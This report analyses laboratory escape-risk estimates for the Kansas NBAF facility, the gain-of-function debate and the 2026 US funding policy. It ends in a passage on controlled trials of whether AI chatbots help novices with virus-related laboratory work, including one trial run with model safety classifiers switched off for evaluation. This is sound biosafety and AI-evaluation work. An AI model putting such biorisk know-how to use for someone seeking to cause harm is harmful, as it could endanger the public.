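DHS's contractors had improved the method by using event trees. They estimated how much virus would be present in each part of the laboratory, then followed it past each safeguard, such as a filter or a respirator. They gave each safeguard a probability of failing and two factors for how much it would reduce the amount of virus, one if it worked and one if it failed. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that path, and multiplied the initial amount of virus by the factors to get the amount released. The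 Council approved of this approach but doubted many of the hundreds of inputs.

The inputs for human error were among the weakest. In 2010, DHS and the Council both thought human error would be the most likely cause of an escape. In the 2012 assessment, however, earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to cause one than all the laboratory's day-to-day operations. If the total risk is 1 in 46,000 a year, operations account for only about 1 in a million. That is very low for a place where people would regularly handle large infected animals, and the Council noted that such small risks were out of line with most modern, complex industrial systems.

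To estimate a human error rate, an analyst can count the mistakes at similar laboratories and divide by the number of times people did the task. If workers at a new laboratory do the task 5,000 times a year, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means five mistakes a year, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one every two years. DHS's rates did not appear to come from published studies or experience of this kind. For at least one route, DHS assumed that NBAF's workers would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled people at similar facilities. Good training might achieve this, but a laboratory that has not opened has no record to show it, so the record of similar laboratories is the better starting point.

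One such assumption concerned respirators. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012), workers without respirators accounted for about half of the 70% in the first assessment. In the second, DHS assumed that everyone working with infected animals would wear one. A published study had found a failure rate of roughly 25% for poorly fitting respirators, and DHS used a tenth of that, 2.5%, because NBAF would require respirators to fit. The Council thought this too optimistic, particularly for people doing heavy work with large animals. It also noted that one study DHS had cited, of workers after Hurricane Katrina, had found a failure rate of around 75%. Trained laboratory staff would probably do better, but that study does not support a rate of 2.5%.

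Even perfect respirators could not account for the new total, because they would have removed about half of the original 70% chance, leaving at least 35%.

The Council's evidence also gives reason to doubt the 2010 estimate. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere do not require respirators. In experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright, a British laboratory, showering and changing clothes was enough to stop workers from carrying a couple of strains between animal rooms. If that is true of other strains, the first assessment overstated the risk from a route that accounted for half of its total. The true risk could therefore be well below 70% and still far above 0.11%.

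### Small errors that multiply

DHS also underestimated how much virus would be available to escape. The Council thought the concentration DHS assumed for spills during some routine procedures was at least 100 times too low. That may overstate the error, since the Council's own range of typical concentrations runs from about three times DHS's figure to nearly 300 times. For the air in animal rooms, DHS relied on two sources and did not use at least four other studies that had found much higher concentrations.

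Errors like these are more serious in an event tree because the model multiplies its inputs. Suppose that an escape requires four failures, whose true probabilities are 10%, 5%, 20% and 10%. An optimistic analyst makes each of them five times too low:

True chance: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1 in 10,000

Estimated chance: 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 1 in 6.25 million

The estimate is too low by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625, though a reviewer might not find any one of the four inputs outrageous. By coincidence, 625 is close to the ratio between 70% and 0.11%. A gap of this size can therefore arise without a gross mistake, though the example does not show that DHS made these particular errors.

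The Council found that most of the doubtful inputs for laboratory operations were too low, even though DHS described its values as conservative. In some cases DHS had chosen the input that gave the lowest risk when other data gave a higher one. If some inputs had been too high and others too low, the errors would have partly cancelled out. A reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time can easily miss this pattern, which is easier to see by counting how many of the doubtful choices lower the result.

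DHS also treated all the events as independent, which can greatly understate a risk when one cause makes several of them more likely, as in the earlier example of skilled attackers. An earthquake could crack a laboratory wall and make staff mistakes more likely. A power failure could affect several safeguards at once, and the Council found that DHS had left power failures out of the trees. DHS also assumed that each safeguard either worked fully or failed completely, but a worn seal or a partly blocked filter may keep working badly without setting off an alarm.

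### Uncertainty that the model left out

The 0.11% estimate looked much more precise than it was because DHS reported only the uncertainty from chance variation. It largely ignored epistemic uncertainty, although some of its inputs had far better evidence behind them than others. It also didn't properly test how the result would change under other reasonable assumptions.

A shortcut may also have lowered the estimate. For the amount of virus and some other inputs, DHS ran the model with a low, a middle and a high value, then combined the results with weights of 5%, 90% and 5%. The Council called this "purely ad hoc" and said DHS should have drawn values at random from the whole range.

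An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the middle estimate of an input is 1, the 5th percentile is 0.01 and the 95th percentile is 100, and that the values form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. DHS's weights give an average of

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 5.9

The true average is about 50 because the rare values above 100 contribute so much to it. The shortcut would underestimate this input by a factor of more than eight. The error would be smaller with a narrower range.

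### Earthquakes and tornadoes

The Council thought DHS had overestimated the risk from natural disasters. Eastern Kansas has few earthquakes, yet DHS ranked them as the most likely cause of an escape. DHS had used a measure of slow ground shaking, although a low building like NBAF is more vulnerable to fast shaking. This made the chance of dangerous shaking about 20 times too high. The Council acknowledged that fast shaking does more damage when it happens, so the exact effect on the risk depends on the building's strength.

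DHS had not properly analysed the building's strength against earthquakes or tornadoes. Engineers normally use a fragility curve, which gives the chance that a building fails at each wind speed or level of shaking. DHS instead assumed that no virus would escape in winds of up to 228 miles per hour, the design limit, and that all the available virus would escape at about 260 to 280. It had no structural analysis to support the upper figure, and the Council expected a strong building to perform better than DHS assumed.

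Ron Trewyn, Kansas State University's vice president for research, told Ziegler in *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess* (2012) that if the natural risks were overstated, the true total was probably below 0.11%. This would follow if the rest of the estimate were sound. Operations accounted for only about 0.005 percentage points of the 0.11%, so without earthquakes and tornadoes the total would be about 0.005%. But if the operational estimate were 625 times too low, correcting it would raise the chance of an escape to about 3% over 50 years, even with no natural disasters.

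The ranking also affects how officials would spend a safety budget. The 2012 assessment would lead them to strengthen the building against earthquakes, but if the Council was right, they would do better to spend it on training and preventing mistakes.

### The decision to build

The Council concluded that the revised assessment was "an insufficient basis" for judging the risks. It also said that this did not show the laboratory's design to be poor. The plans appeared sound and seemed to meet international safety standards, though they were only 65% complete at the time. The distinction is fair, because a laboratory can be well designed even if the estimate of its risks is wrong.

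Kansas Governor Sam Brownback and Senators Pat Roberts and Jerry Moran said the review met all of Congress's requirements and that construction should go ahead. They had a good case on a literal reading, because the 2011 act required a review but didn't say that DHS had to pass it. The state also had a large financial interest in the result. KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational* (2026) reports that Kansas committed $105 million in matching funds and that the university expected the laboratory to bring the state $3.5 billion in economic benefits over 20 years.

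Gregory Baecher, who chaired the second review, told Ziegler that none of the numbers was reliable enough for judging the risk. When asked whether DHS needed a third assessment before building, he said that was for Congress to decide. The Council's instructions did not allow it to judge the choice of Kansas or assess the laboratory's safety independently. Congress therefore had only an estimate that its own reviewers had rejected.

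DHS finished the design in 2012 and went ahead with construction, breaking ground on the laboratory's power and utility plant in 2013 and on the laboratory itself in 2015.

Withholding the money forced DHS to publish its reasoning, submit to two outside reviews and adopt a better method. But Congress had not decided what should happen if a review was unfavorable, so it lost most of its leverage once DHS had produced the documents. A numerical limit might not have helped, since 0.11% would have met almost any limit and DHS would have had even more reason to produce a low figure. Requiring DHS to rerun its model with the reviewers' preferred inputs before spending the money would have been more useful, because Congress would at least have seen how much the estimate changed.

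### The laboratory since construction

In 2018 the government proposed moving responsibility for running NBAF from DHS to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and the two departments signed an agreement the next year. DHS would finish the building and commission it, which means testing that its systems work as intended. The agreement did not specify whether this testing had to meet the standard for registration with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens. The 2011 act had also required work without defining what would make it acceptable.

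DHS delivered its commissioning report in July 2023. Outside reviewers hired by USDA found no major exceptions in the design or construction, but said some required commissioning tasks had not been done. They recorded 5 failures, 117 inconclusive items and 57 missing ones. USDA accepted the $1.25 billion laboratory anyway in February 2024, because its officials thought owning it was the quickest way to get it repaired, although they did not yet know how much work it needed.

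The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) concluded that DHS had not properly configured or commissioned the laboratory for high-level work with animals. By September 2025 a contractor had listed 115 groups of problems, many of them found in hundreds of places. Sixteen were serious enough that the laboratory could fail a registration inspection, including faults in air supply, air pressure and the sealing of rooms. USDA had separately found 34 problems with handling animals safely, such as pens that could not hold animals during cleaning, and had fixed 21 of them.

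The inspectors put the cost to USDA at $78.4 million as of April 2026. This consisted of $16.3 million for repairs, $26.8 million for new commissioning and $35.3 million in running costs for laboratories that could not do their intended work. USDA agreed with the findings but said the figure was not the full cost of making NBAF operational.

The faults the inspectors found support the Council's objection to treating safeguards as either perfect or useless, since a poorly sealed room still gives partial protection. They also show why a favourable review of unfinished plans could not establish how the completed building would perform. They do not show that either risk estimate was right, because the inspectors did not estimate the chance of an escape and found the faults before dangerous pathogens arrived, as an inspection should.

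At the time of the inspection, NBAF was operating only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, and foot-and-mouth virus requires level 3. USDA expected to obtain registration for level 3 in spring 2027 and had no date for level 4, so the laboratory has no operating record to check either estimate against. Even ten years without an outbreak would not show which estimate is right, because the chance of that would still be about 78% if the 2010 figure were correct.

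## Gain-of-function research: rival estimates and the rules that followed

Foot-and-mouth virus, the main hazard at the Kansas laboratory, already circulates in nature. Scientists in a few other laboratories alter viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous to people than any found in nature. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines a gain of function broadly, as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Much of this research has nothing to do with pandemics. The dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses are close to starting a pandemic, and critics fear that the experiments could start one.

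### The ferret experiments and the funding pause

H5N1, a bird influenza that infected people in the early 2000s, killed about 60% of those known to have caught it but seldom passed from person to person. Two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, looked for genetic changes that would help it spread among mammals. They tested their altered viruses on ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza research. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* (2021) reports that both laboratories created viruses that spread more easily. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked them to delay publication while it considered whether the details could help someone make a weapon. In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments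 for 60 days. They did not end the pause until a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

In October 2014 the US government imposed its own pause, stopping new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 18 of the more than 250 projects on these viruses at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The government planned to get a formal risk assessment before it wrote a new policy. Meanwhile, scientists on opposite sides of the debate published their own estimates, six weeks apart.

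### Two calculations from one set of accident reports

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered what they called an illustrative calculation. They began with accidents that US laboratories reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 2004 to 2010. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

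They then needed the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. One simulation had put this at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying by the accident rate gives

0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year

Past influenza pandemics infected between 24% and 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work. Most of that range comes from the assumed fatality rate, which varies 60-fold.

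One of their intermediate figures appears to be a mistake. They give the death toll of such a pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but with a world population of 7 billion, their inputs produce about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The lower end of their final estimate is still consistent with the inputs, because the 2,000 expected deaths they report match a 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths, whereas the same chance of 2 million deaths would give only 200.

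They also estimated the risk from a different accident record. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. Using this rate, they estimated 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that these were averages for laboratories unlike his own. He started from the same CDC reports and the same 5% to 60% chance of spread, then lowered the estimate for each precaution at his Rotterdam laboratory. He concluded that the laboratory, which ten people could enter, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The table converts both calculations to the yearly risk at one laboratory.

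| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections counted | 4, from any organism | Fewer than 1, since none was viral | 4 times |
| Measure of exposure | 2,044 laboratory-years | 70,000 worker-years, applied to 10 workers | 3.4 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | No discount | Assumed to cut infections tenfold | 10 times |
| Vaccination | No discount | 65% effective | 2.9 times |
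| Antiviral drug after exposure | No discount | 80% effective | 5 times |
| **Chance of an infection per year** | **1 in 500** | **Below 1 in 1 million** | **About 2,000 times** |
| Infected workers give off less virus | No discount | Assumed hundredfold | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No discount | About hundredfold | 100 times |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | No discount | Assumed twofold | 2 times |
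| **Chance that an infection spreads** | **5% to 60%** | **0.00025% to 0.003%** | **20,000 times** |
| **Yearly chance of both** | **1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000** | **Below 1 in 33 billion** | **About 40 million times** |

### Where the gap comes from

The choice of accident data has relatively little effect. Counting only viral infections and measuring exposure by worker together account for a factor of about 14. The largest difference is in the chance that an infected worker infects anyone else, which Fouchier estimates to be 20,000 times lower. On a logarithmic scale, half of that reduction comes from quarantine, and nearly all the rest comes from his assumption that vaccinated and treated workers would give off a hundredth as much virus.

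Fouchier had reasons for both figures. An adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker would meet a partner or nobody. He also cited clinical studies of vaccines and oseltamivir, the antiviral drug his laboratory used. But quarantine and drugs only help if somebody notices the exposure. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and that Fouchier's combined discount of 10,000 applies in full to the other nine. The fraction of the original risk that remains is

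0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

The risk therefore falls tenfold, not ten-thousandfold. The true reduction would be somewhat greater, because vaccination would still give some protection in the unnoticed cases, but stricter quarantine would hardly change it. This correction alone raises Fouchier's limit from 1 in 33 billion to about 1 in 33 million a year. The assumption that one infection in ten is missed falls within the range of around 5% to 15% that Lipsitch and Inglesby report from the simulation they had used, in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

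An unnoticed exposure would defeat the drug and the quarantine together, so this is another case of one cause running through several steps.

### The replies

Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. He had taken the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to mean that the rate was below 1 in 2,044. The usual statistical rule, which divides three by the number of years observed, gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.15%, barely lower than the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. They also pointed to infections from high-containment virus laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and to evidence that laboratories everywhere underreport infections.

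Critics called the tenfold discount for better containment arbitrary. In three accidents at the CDC's own laboratories in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Sealed cabinets at the sending laboratory cannot protect workers at the receiving one, who may also be unvaccinated against the organism. The treatment of human error was also a weakness in the Kansas estimate, because DHS assumed unusually careful workers.

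Some of the discounts may count the same protection twice. Many workers in the CDC's records were already vaccinated or were treated promptly after an exposure, so the 0.2% partly reflects those measures. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought drugs and vaccines would more realistically reduce a worker's infectiousness by a factor of five to eight than by a factor of 100. They thought even that reduction would require the laboratory to catch the infection early and the drug to work on the altered virus.

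Fouchier was right that an assessment of one laboratory should consider its equipment, and his critics agreed. He also noted that a decade of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. That is mildly reassuring, but even if ten laboratories had worked for the whole decade, by the same rule the infection rate could still be up to 3% per laboratory per year.

The two sides also disagreed about how deadly an escaped virus would be. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, and that the 60% fatality rate for H5N1 left out mild cases that no doctor had tested. Lipsitch and Inglesby found little evidence that many cases had been missed. All six ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had survived, but with so few animals the true death rate could still have been as high as 46%.

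They then applied Fouchier's argument to the benefits. If a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets are dangerous to people, the risk of the experiments falls to a quarter of the original estimate. But health officials who use the results to pick out dangerous viruses in nature will be wrong at least three times out of four. This is a strong reply to the claim that the experiments give early warning of pandemics, but a weaker one to Fouchier's other claim, that they improve basic knowledge of how viruses spread.

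A more general objection is that an extremely small estimate can only be as reliable as the argument behind it, and no argument about laboratory practice is reliable enough to support a figure of once in 33 billion years. If there is even a 1% chance that Fouchier's model is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 a year, this possibility alone contributes an annual risk of 1 in a million, more than 30,000 times his upper limit.

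The higher estimate has problems too. It applies the record of many laboratories and many organisms to one kind of influenza work, and the paper that proposed it lists several reasons why it might be too high. Agreement among the critics adds little support. *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) warned of the same danger, but Fouchier lists it among the papers that took the 0.2% rate from the CDC reports, so several publications rely on the same four infections.

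Even if an excellent laboratory's risk were a hundred times lower, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would still imply 20 to 14,000 expected deaths a year. An official could ask for a substantial benefit in return without accepting their exact estimate. That benefit would be needed even if, as Fouchier remarked, natural pandemics, at about one every 30 years, are much more frequent than laboratory ones, because the experiments would add to the natural risk unless they helped to prevent it.

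### Gryphon's comparison with natural viruses

Both sides expected the official assessment to do better. Fouchier thought it would have to measure how well each precaution worked, and Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors with no personal stake to decide how much credit to give his laboratory. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and commissioned a separate study of the ethics, as NSABB (2016) describes. NSABB had already advised on the assessment's design in its *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015).

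Gryphon spent eight months assessing gain-of-function research on influenza viruses and coronaviruses. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) divides the work into three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a semi-quantitative assessment of theft and misuse, and a separate assessment of benefits. In the assessment of theft and misuse, human intentions posed the same difficulty as in the 2006 bioterrorism model. In both risk assessments, Gryphon aimed to find how much the danger changed when scientists worked with a modified virus instead of a natural one.

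Gryphon chose relative risk because it lacked the data for an absolute estimate. Nobody had measured how often workers made certain mistakes or how often some safeguards failed, although researchers could have collected this information. A comparison avoids part of the problem. If *a* is the yearly chance that a worker becomes infected, *s* the chance that the infection spreads and *d* the deaths that follow, then the ratio of the risks is

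(a × s₁ × d₁) / (a × s₀ × d₀) = (s₁ × d₁) / (s₀ × d₀)

where 1 marks the modified virus and 0 the natural one. The accident rate cancels out, provided that the same people handle both viruses in the same way.

In an invented example, a modification raises the chance of spread from 10% to 20% and the deaths from 1 million to 3 million. The modified virus is six times as risky, whatever the accident rate. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of one infection in 500 years, switching to it adds

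(0.2 × 3 million − 0.1 × 1 million) / 500 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

At Fouchier's rate of one in a million years, it adds half a death. A funder could use the ratio to decide which experiments need the most scrutiny, but not whether the risk of any experiment is acceptable. The normalised bioterrorism ranking had the same limitation, although DHS had absolute figures it could have restored, while Gryphon had no reliable ones.

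The ratio also depends on which natural virus is used for comparison. A modified strain might be ten times as risky as a seasonal influenza virus and half as risky as the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. An official who heard only the second comparison might suppose that the experiment was safe. The choice of virus was open to debate, and Casagrande put the use of the 1918 strain on the agenda when he presented the study to the National Academies in February 2016.

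Outside reviewers had little time to examine Gryphon's report. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages. He thought it would be nearly impossible for anyone to follow the whole analysis in that time, so he reviewed only the chapter on accidents and worked largely from Gryphon's own numbers. This was a serious weakness, because a reader who can check only one chapter may miss errors that run through the whole analysis. The advisory board did invite wider criticism at its January 2016 meeting, where it asked whether the study had overstated or understated any risks or benefits (NSABB, *All Session I Presentations*, 2016).

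### How to count the benefits

Gryphon described the benefits qualitatively, so nobody could subtract the risks from them. Someone still had to judge whether, for example, better knowledge of transmission was worth a sixfold increase in danger.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed a stricter test. A funder should compare two ways of spending the same money, one that includes the risky experiments and one that expands safer work instead. Only the additional benefit from the first option counts as a benefit of the experiments. If a risky programme has a 1% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 100,000 lives, its expected benefit is 1,000 lives. If a safer programme of equal cost has a 0.9% chance of the same result, its expected benefit is 900 lives, so the risky programme adds only 100.

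Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based a similar argument on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research on people written after the Second World War. Under the Code, an experiment that endangers life must offer enough humanitarian benefit to offset the risk, and there must be no safer way to get that benefit. The argument is if anything stronger for pandemic pathogens, because the Code covers volunteers and a pandemic would kill people who never agreed to take part.

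Defenders could point to practical uses. CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether the CDC had picked the right viruses. The strain that caused the 2009 influenza pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, so officials relying on that sign might have focused on other strains. They also answered the common argument that research brings unforeseen benefits by pointing out that other research funded with the same money would bring them too.

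The comparison is fair but hard to make, because a funder has to estimate the results of research that nobody has done, for both options. Safer research may also be unable to answer some questions. For example, scientists could prove that a few mutations were enough for H5N1 to spread between ferrets only by making a version that did. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this but could find no effect of the result on preparations for an H5N1 pandemic, since responsible governments had already been planning for one.

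### From the board's advice to the 2025 order

The advisory board recommended that the government lift the pause once it had a system for reviewing the riskiest projects. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework and ended the pause in December 2017. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is "likely highly transmissible", likely capable of spreading uncontrollably and likely to cause serious illness or death. Extra review applied only to pathogens that scientists had enhanced, so natural pathogens were exempt however dangerous they were.

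Under the framework, reviewers still compared an experiment's pathogen with what exists in nature, as Gryphon had, but they did so in words rather than numbers. They had to decide whether a pathogen was "likely" to spread widely, with no probability attached to the word. Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted a quantitative estimate for every experiment before it was funded. Three years of work on risk assessment instead produced a better procedure for expert judgement. This was a reasonable outcome given how little Gryphon could establish about accident rates, but it gave institutions little incentive to collect the missing data.

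Outsiders need to see the reasons for a decision when it rests on judgement rather than calculation. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish each review before the research began and to require senior officials to sign approvals. They also wanted common rules with other countries, since an accident in one country could harm all of them.

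A 2024 policy combined the rules for enhanced pathogens with older rules for research that could be misused. It relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Before it had much time to work, Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 required a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH and the Department of Agriculture issued their own instructions that summer. Kuiken, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, noted that the old policies still applied in the meantime (Kuiken 2025). Scientists therefore had to follow both the existing rules and the suspension.

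### What assessors must judge under the 2026 policy

The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment belongs in this category if it meets two conditions:

- It seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, which include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect different hosts.
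- It "could result in significant negative societal consequences", for instance an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of agricultural trade.

A funding agency may pay for research that only "could potentially" produce one of these outcomes, but a new independent board must first review the work and check that it does not fall into the prohibited category.

The policy sets no numerical standard for any of these judgements. It says an experiment has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but "highly unlikely". It does not define "substantial risk". Three reviewers could therefore agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible, but one might call that substantial and refuse funding, another might call it non-trivial and send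 the proposal to the board, and the third might call it highly unlikely and let the work proceed.

These probabilities concern the result of the experiment. The policy sets no threshold for the chance that a virus then escapes, which accounts for most of the 40-million-fold gap between the two estimates. That chance is covered only by the word "could" in the second condition. Even perfect containment would not clearly exempt an experiment meant to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy and writes for the group Biosafety Now, concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

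In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition. If experts cannot agree within a factor of a million on how often an accident will happen, a government can reasonably refuse to fund the most dangerous experiments, whatever their exact risk. But it will also refuse to fund some safe experiments with real benefits.

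A footnote to the policy's definition of "dangerous" research says that assessors should weigh the value of new medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Deciding whether research is dangerous therefore includes judging whether it is worth its risk. This mixes risk assessment with risk management, and a reader who learns only that a project was not "dangerous" cannot tell whether the reviewers thought harm unlikely or thought the benefits large enough. The policy explicitly requires potential benefits to exceed potential risks only for reviews expedited in emergencies or on national security grounds.

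Scientists assess their own proposals first. They must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition, and their institution must certify the answer. For borderline work, the scientists and a committee of at least five experts at their institution write a full assessment of risks and benefits, with a plan to reduce the risks. The independent board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

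The policy does not bind institutions that take no federal money, although it encourages them to follow the same procedures. It also exempts purely computational work, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern is involved. A scientist who plans to make an agent designed this way must go through the same review as anyone else.

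### Too broad, too vague, or both

The list of outcomes covers a lot of ordinary research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) points out that institutions must check all their life sciences research, including work with organisms that earlier lists left out. Changing the hosts that a virus can infect is one of the seven outcomes, and the policy does not require the change to make the virus more dangerous to people. Fouchier's 2015 letter describes how scientists produced the weakened strains in a common childhood vaccine by adapting measles, mumps and rubella viruses to laboratory cells. Under the 2026 definition, similar work would have to rely on the condition about societal consequences, or the footnote about countermeasures, to avoid the prohibition.

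Infectious disease and biosafety experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Whether they are right depends largely on how reviewers interpret the policy's definitions. Because the penalties are so severe, a cautious university may refuse borderline projects before any federal expert sees them, and nobody will record the resulting losses to the country.

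*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a working paper published by the research institute RAND in September 2026, proposes that federal agencies adopt defined criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. RAND intends the criteria to make these decisions objective and transparent, and to help both expert reviewers and AI systems that screen proposals.

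The case for shared criteria is strong when thousands of scientists must classify their own work. Without them, two universities could give opposite answers about the same experiment, and a scientist accused of a false statement could not easily show that the answer had been reasonable. Shared criteria would also let the government test its own system by sending the same twenty proposals to several panels and counting how often they agreed. If the panels often disagreed, officials would know before anyone lost funding that the definitions needed work.

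Wain-Hobson takes the opposite view and welcomes individual review of borderline cases, because no set of lists can anticipate everything biologists will try. The government had a similar reason for moving away from lists of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research. Scientists may also design experiments to fall just short of a fixed criterion. Fixed criteria would not supply the missing accident data either.

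These objections count against criteria that decide every case automatically, but they are weaker against criteria that settle common cases and leave unfamiliar ones to a panel. The independent board will have to choose an arrangement of this kind, because the policy requires it to write its own criteria and procedures. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to establish the board and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. The guidance would be most useful if it included worked examples, with an approximate probability beside each use of "substantial", "non-trivial" and "highly unlikely".

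## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

The 2026 policy on gain-of-function research applies mainly to trained scientists at funded institutions. Governments and AI companies also worry that people with no laboratory training might use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to do work that used to take years of study. Researchers have run controlled trials to test whether LLMs help them do this. The trials produce data, which the bioterrorism and laboratory estimates mostly lacked, but there may still be too little to answer the question.

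### Why a high test score is not uplift

By early 2025, AI systems were scoring higher than specialists on biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities.

A benchmark score describes the AI system alone, while uplift is a difference between two groups of people:

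uplift = P(success with AI and the internet) − P(success with the internet only)

A system that answers 90% of questions correctly gives no uplift if its users could have found the same answers by searching, or if they cannot put the answers into practice. A novice may ask the wrong question, or accept a wrong answer that an expert would catch. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn by watching and practising.

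To measure uplift, researchers recruit people of a stated skill level and randomly assign them to an AI group or to a control group that has only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers decide in advance what counts as success (the endpoint). The people who score the results do not know which group produced them (blinding).

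The first studies tested planning, not laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which students used chatbots to plan a biological attack. It had no control group, so it could not show whether the students would have done just as well with the internet alone. Two studies published in January 2024 had control groups. RAND recruited 45 people with varied expertise, and OpenAI recruited 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

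### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers assigned 77 of them to an AI group, which could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 were the control group, which could use the internet on devices that blocked AI tools.

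Participants worked largely as isolated beginners would. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to LLMs, but no protocols and no help from staff. For each task they got a goal and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. The five tasks used non-pathogenic materials and together modelled how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

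Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time, so the trial gave no evidence that AI helped on this measure. Both rates were far below expectations.

| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
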